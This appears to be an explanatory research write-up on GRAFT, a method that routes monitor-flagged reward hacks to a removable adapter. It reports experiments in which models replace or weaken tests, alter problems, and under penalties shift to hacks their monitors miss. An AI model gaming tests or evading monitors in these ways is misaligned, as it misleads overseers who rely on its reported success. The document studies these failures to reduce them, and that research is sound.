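Without the doubling, the monitor would act as an indirect reward, and the effect could be large. Suppose a missed hack, which updates both adapters, became 2% more common per step and a caught hack 1% more common. If they started out equally common, the missed hack would be about seven times as common as the caught one after 200 steps, even though both earned the same reward.

Adam, the standard optimizer, could undo the doubling. It divides each parameter's step by a running average of that parameter's recent gradient sizes, so a gradient that is always twice as large produces the same step. Ward and colleagues therefore compute the average from the gradients before masking and doubling.

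In the opening example, GRPO's ordinary mean would give the three unflagged attempts advantages of +1, −1 and −1. These add up to −1, so on balance the retain adapter would learn to make the policy's unflagged answers less likely. Leaving the caught hack out of the mean prevents this, because the advantages become +1.33, −0.67 and −0.67, which add up to zero.

As a side effect, if a group contains only one unflagged attempt, that attempt's reward equals the mean, so its advantage is zero. A policy that is caught hacking in 15 of 16 attempts therefore learns nothing from the one honest solution.

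The type of adapter can matter too. LoRA, a popular type, adds learned weights to an existing weight matrix. If two additions $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ were free to take any value, the network would depend only on their sum, so that

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2}$$

on every unflagged attempt, and both adapters would learn the same thing. Real LoRA adapters are more restricted, but Ward and colleagues did see weaker separation with them and chose separate neurons instead. Roland and colleagues found little difference between the two types when pretraining a model on fully labeled data, where every example has an assigned destination.

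### One question with a blind spot

The question about a banana's color shows how GRAFT and a penalty each handle the same blind spot. The table uses the 10-point penalty that Ward and colleagues chose for this environment.

| Answer | Reward | Flagged? | Reward with penalty | Adapters updated by GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 | Both |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 | Forget |
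| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 | Both |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 | Forget |

With the penalty, the answer with the highest reward contains "indeed", and a larger penalty would not change that. GRAFT rewards "actually" and "indeed" equally, but the third answer still gets a higher reward than the first and still updates the retain adapter. The equal reward therefore doesn't explain why the retain adapter would fail to learn the word.

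### An arithmetic game with three hacks

The main reinforcement learning test used Qwen3-8B in the Countdown-Code environment. The model gets some numbers and a target, and has to write an expression that reaches the target using each number once. It returns two files, one with the solution and one with the test that checks it. For the numbers 44, 19 and 35 and the target 98, an honest answer is 44 + 19 + 35. The model can also cheat in three ways:

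- replace the test with one that always passes
- delete the check that each number appears exactly once, after which the expression "98" would pass
- change the numbers or the target to make an easier problem

The monitor catches every hack of the first kind and none of the others. Before reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples that included some hacks, so that it would explore hacking more consistently. The model then hacked in 4.7% of attempts, and more than half of those hacks were of kinds the monitor misses.

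With a reward penalty, the policy stopped replacing the test and instead deleted the check in about 26% of attempts. Other penalty sizes gave similar results. A developer who could see only the reward and the monitor's flags would have chosen a model that hacked in 28% of attempts, and might have thought it did not hack at all.

With GRAFT, the full policy replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. After the ablation, hacking of all kinds fell to an average of 1.6% over eight runs. When Ward and colleagues let every attempt update both adapters and then removed one, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts, so routing accounts for most of the reduction.

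The deployed model also got better at the game. On a version where hacking is impossible, it solved 79.2% of problems, up from 60.2% before training. This 19-point gain is based on the paper's results table, but the gain reported in its text is roughly 16 points. Without anchor updates, the model solved 77.8% and hacked in 0.4%, which is not a significant difference.

Inoculation prompting is a simpler alternative to GRAFT. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is wanted or acceptable, and drop the instruction afterward. The method needs no monitor during training. It did worse than GRAFT in the main test, but it matched GRAFT on both hacking and problem-solving when only half of the prompts allowed hacks.

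The game barely tests the hardest question. The missed kinds of hack never became common during GRAFT training, so the retain adapter had few examples of them to learn from.

### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, in six simple environments. Half of the prompts in each environment allow a hack, and each monitor is a fixed rule with a deliberate gap. The last two columns show how often the model hacked before training.

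| Task | Rewarded hack | What the monitor misses | All hacks | Missed hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it more often | Repeats with other words in between | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Add two numbers | Words such as "indeed" | Hacks without "indeed" | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| Sort a list | Copying it unsorted | Copies with commas or similar between entries | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Answer questions about objects | Words such as "indeed" | Hacks with only "indeed" | 8.0% | 6.4% |
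| Answer questions about cities | Words such as "indeed" | Hacks without "indeed" | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Answer a persona's questions | Flattering words | Hacks without "beautiful" | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Penalties and screening shifted the policy almost entirely to hacks that the monitor missed. The full policy under GRAFT kept hacking but did not learn to avoid the monitor. Once ablated, the policy hacked less than any other trained policy. It also did better on the intended tasks than the untrained model, though often worse than a policy trained with a penalty.

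Ward and colleagues also weakened the monitor by randomly making it miss hacks it could catch, until it flagged only one in ten of them. GRAFT led to less hacking than the penalty at every detection rate, and in many cases it still cut hacking a great deal at the lowest rate.

Anchor updates mattered more here than in the arithmetic game. Without them, performance on the intended task fell to almost zero in two environments and below the untrained model's in a third. Roland and colleagues saw the same dependence in pretraining. When one of the removable modules was always on during training on general text, the rest of the network did noticeably worse alone than when the module was on only about half the time.

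For the anchor updates in these runs, Ward and colleagues ran the retain adapter alone on the same hackable tasks instead of in a separate environment, with a 2-point penalty for flagged attempts. These retain-only attempts made up a fifth of all attempts. In them, "indeed" still earns its extra 0.1 in the questions about objects, so the retain adapter has the same incentive that led the penalized policy to use the word. By the earlier calculation, the hack should gradually move into the retain adapter, yet hacking there stayed low. Ward and colleagues note that the retain adapter incurs the monitor's penalty in far fewer attempts than the penalized policy does. That might only delay the hack's move into the retain adapter, and longer runs would be needed to find out.

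In another set of runs, the anchor attempts used only prompts that don't allow hacks. Hacking at deployment stayed at zero even with 16 target attempts for every anchor attempt. Penalties failed to eliminate hacking in five of the six environments, even when half of the attempts used prompts that don't allow hacks. These runs are weaker evidence that GRAFT preserves useful skills, because the anchor attempts may have taught those skills directly.

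### A supervised test with coding agents

In the largest GRAFT experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B without reinforcement learning on Terminal Wrench, a collection of leading models' attempts at multi-step coding tasks. Half of the training examples were hacks. Only a random fifth of the hacks had labels, so unlabeled hacks made up 40% of the training data. The retain adapter learned from nearly all of these unlabeled hacks. About 1% of examples served as anchor updates, and these could include hacks too.

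The evaluation used 99 new tasks with exploitable graders. When a prompt told the models to look for exploits, the GRAFT model did not hack once. The untrained model hacked in roughly 30% of tasks, as did a model trained only on honest examples. Without routing, the rate was about 80%. With no hacks in 99 tasks, the GRAFT model's true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

Surprisingly, a model trained on so many hacks hacked less than one that saw none. This may be because the retain adapter learned to counteract the forget adapter on honest examples, and kept doing so after the forget adapter was removed. The earlier toy network had a similar solution, in which the kept part output 5 and the removed part −4. Ward and colleagues point out that refusing to hack when told to is not always desirable, because the model is ignoring its instructions.

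Without the special prompt, the methods were hard to tell apart on this test. Most hacked in fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run.

### Three explanations

Ward and colleagues propose three reasons why the retain adapter might learn little from missed hacks.

The simplest explanation is preempted exploration. A policy that already earns full reward from caught hacks has little to gain from other kinds, so it rarely tries them. This fits the arithmetic game, but it can't explain the supervised test, where the training data were fixed, or the toy environments where the policy produced missed hacks throughout training.

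Preemption also makes missed hacks rarer without making each one harmless. Suppose a group of 16 attempts has 12 caught hacks and one missed hack, each earning 1 point, and three failures that earn nothing. With GRPO's usual mean, the missed hack's advantage would be about +0.48. GRAFT leaves the caught hacks out of the mean, which raises the missed hack's advantage to about +1.92. The caught hacks get the same advantage, so missed hacks don't become more common relative to caught ones in the full policy. But each missed hack still pushes the retain adapter strongly toward hacking.

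The next explanation is inoculation, which makes each push smaller. If the forget adapter has already made missed hacks likely, there is less left to learn from them. For a simple choice between actions, the push on an action's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the action's current probability, so raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the push to a ninth.

In supervised training, that reduces the total push, because the number of missed hacks is fixed. In reinforcement learning, a policy that is nine times as likely to produce a missed hack also produces nine times as many. The average push is therefore the same, since it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 in both cases. This rough calculation suggests that inoculation should help the supervised model more, and the retain adapter did handle a large supply of missed hacks best in the supervised test.

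Ward and colleagues also tested a version with inoculation alone. They trained the forget adapter on the labeled hacks, froze it, and only then trained the retain adapter on the other data. GRAFT did better, which suggests that a fixed inoculation does not fully explain GRAFT's results.

The remaining explanation is absorption, which Ward and colleagues define more narrowly than Cloud and colleagues did. For Ward and colleagues, it means that a larger share of each update goes to the forget adapter because that adapter already has features useful for hacking. Cloud and colleagues also included the idea that the quarantined features leave little error to correct, which Ward and colleagues count as inoculation.

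They have little evidence for this. In exploratory toy runs, gradient sizes did not clearly differ between the adapters. The forget adapter did learn something broader than one trick, though. On programming problems with a similar format, the full policy from the arithmetic game hacked in 39.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It most often hard-coded the expected answers, which was impossible in the arithmetic game. After the ablation, the rate fell to 9.9%. But the extra hacking disappeared in four of five variants whose prompts differed more from the arithmetic game.

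### Missing labels in supervised training

Stronger evidence on absorption comes from supervised training, where researchers can hide labels and measure what the kept parameters learn. Shilov and colleagues did this when they tested removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They also trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and used these to estimate how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to match a routed model's skill in Spanish.

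With a fifth of the Spanish unlabeled, the routed model was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without labels. After the ablation, it did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of the second number to the first, here about 0.007, the leakage. Filtering out only the labeled Spanish would have a leakage of 1, since the model would learn fully from the unlabeled Spanish. In their largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when at least 60% of the Spanish was labeled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

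They also measured unmasked gradients in a model trained with perfect labels. Spanish text mostly updated the parameters reserved for Spanish, as absorption predicts. But it also updated the other parameters, which matter most for a quarantine, almost as strongly as English text did. Since so little Spanish leaked, Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size. If so, the weak separation that Ward and colleagues saw in gradient sizes doesn't rule out absorption.

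In a sweep over labeling errors, routing removed Spanish better than filtering at almost every error rate, except when the labels caught all of it. However, the routed model was usually somewhat worse at English. In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model lost about as much general knowledge as it would have if trained with 5% less compute.

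In that test, the model was poor at biology even before the ablation, about as good as an ordinary model after 15% of its training. The reserved part was small and learned slowly. If a forget adapter learned caught hacks that slowly during reinforcement learning, the full policy would be more likely to explore other hacks, and preemption would weaken.

Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels on a model with 400 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Half of the data had no labels, and all modules learned from those examples. After removing the modules, the researchers measured the remaining knowledge of the four fields by finding the point in an ordinary model's training when it had the same loss. That point was 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered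 data with the same gaps in the labels.

They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size in the removed fields. Roland and colleagues note in a summary of the work that larger models still knew more about those fields than smaller ones. These runs used complete labels, so they don't show whether absorption improves with scale. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later reinforcement learning would preserve the separation.

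Apart from the gaps in the Wikipedia categories, the labels in these two studies were hidden at random. A monitor with a blind spot instead misses the same kind of hack every time. Cloud and colleagues have some evidence on this from language models. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons, deleted those neurons and repaired the model with brief training on general text. They then retrained it on two virology texts to see how easily the knowledge came back. The model's loss on virology was still 0.171 higher than before, even with the 20 words left out, while its loss on general text was only 0.032 higher. Routing a few words had therefore localized some of the surrounding knowledge. A missed hack may be less closely related to a caught one than words in the same text are to each other.

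### Where routing fails

Changing which hacks the monitor misses can make GRAFT fail. In the addition task, the monitor normally catches answers with "indeed" and misses those that use only "actually", "exactly" or "quite". When Ward and colleagues swapped the two groups, the deployed model hacked in about 60% of attempts. Similar swaps in the city and persona tasks did little harm.

The swapped monitor follows the same word rule as the one in the questions about objects, where GRAFT works. The starting mix of hacks doesn't explain the difference either, since at the start the monitor misses 80% of them in the questions about objects and at most about 81% in the swapped addition task. A likelier cause is which hacks the policy learns when nothing stops it. Ward and colleagues designed each environment so that unmonitored training would end with many hacks that the monitor catches, and the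 swap probably reversed this in the addition task. They say they did not tune the split between caught and missed hacks to suit GRAFT, but the six environments favor it because they give the forget adapter plenty of examples. GRAFT may do much worse if the monitor misses the hack that the policy is most likely to learn.

A policy can also stop producing honest work. In a harder version of the sorting task, the prompts only hinted subtly at when copying the list would earn a reward. The policy copied it every time, leaving the retain adapter no honest attempts to learn from. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts. GRAFT could not do this without changing the reward.

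Removing the forget adapter may also remove some useful skill. In the four variants of the programming tests where the adapter caused no extra hacking, removing it still lowered the share of problems solved by 3 to 7 percentage points. In some toy runs, hacking in the deployed model fell only after the full policy's reward had stopped rising, so ending training when the reward leveled off would have left more hacking in the deployed model.

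### Routing without labels

A 2026 blog post, which Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent work, describes an experiment that tried to route without labeled attempts. The experimenter used the coding environment where a program can redefine run_tests(). They computed a steering vector from about 20 purpose-written pairs of hacking and honest solutions, taking the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two kinds. They then routed attempts whose gradients resembled the hacking side to a removable adapter.

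With routing, the deployed model hacked on none of 32 test prompts, compared with 32.3% without it. But a placebo vector, made from texts about vampires and werewolves, also brought hacking to zero. A random direction gave 9.4%, or three hacks in 32, too few to distinguish from zero with confidence.

This happened because the experimenter, to save computing time, had added four ready-made hacks to every batch during the first 30 steps, while the model wrote the honest solutions itself. Separating outside text from the model's own was therefore enough to identify the hacks, and almost any meaningful direction could do that. When the model produced all the attempts itself, none of the steering vectors classified them precisely enough to use for routing.

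The experimenter then dropped the router and used the vector only to set the adapters' starting weights, pointing one toward hacking and the other away from it. After training, the model hacked in 52.9% of test attempts with both adapters on and in 19.5% with the hacking adapter removed. It solved 17.2% of the problems. With the two starting directions reversed, it hacked in 22% and solved 15%. If the vector's meaning had caused most of the reduction, the reversed version should have done much worse. Removing half of what the model had learned may account for a large part of the reduction.

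The placebo would also be a useful control for a learned gate. If a gate trained on an irrelevant distinction quarantines hacks just as well, the experiment probably contains a shortcut.

### What a learned gate would change

All the GRAFT experiments used fixed rules or labels for routing, so the results are not direct evidence about a gate that trains alongside the policy. Ward and colleagues also did not test a language model as the monitor. A language model's errors would be less regular than those of a word list.

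If the gate were trained on the task reward, its incentives would differ between the two versions of GRAFT. In the arithmetic game, the monitor's output never changes the reward, so the gate would have little incentive to prefer either route. In the toy environments, a flag lowers the reward by 2 points in every anchor attempt. The gate would therefore get more reward by flagging less, so the anchor updates, which keep the final model usable, would bring back the incentive to misroute. Developers could avoid this by using anchor tasks that the policy cannot hack, or by basing the anchor penalty on a separate monitor that the reward does not train.
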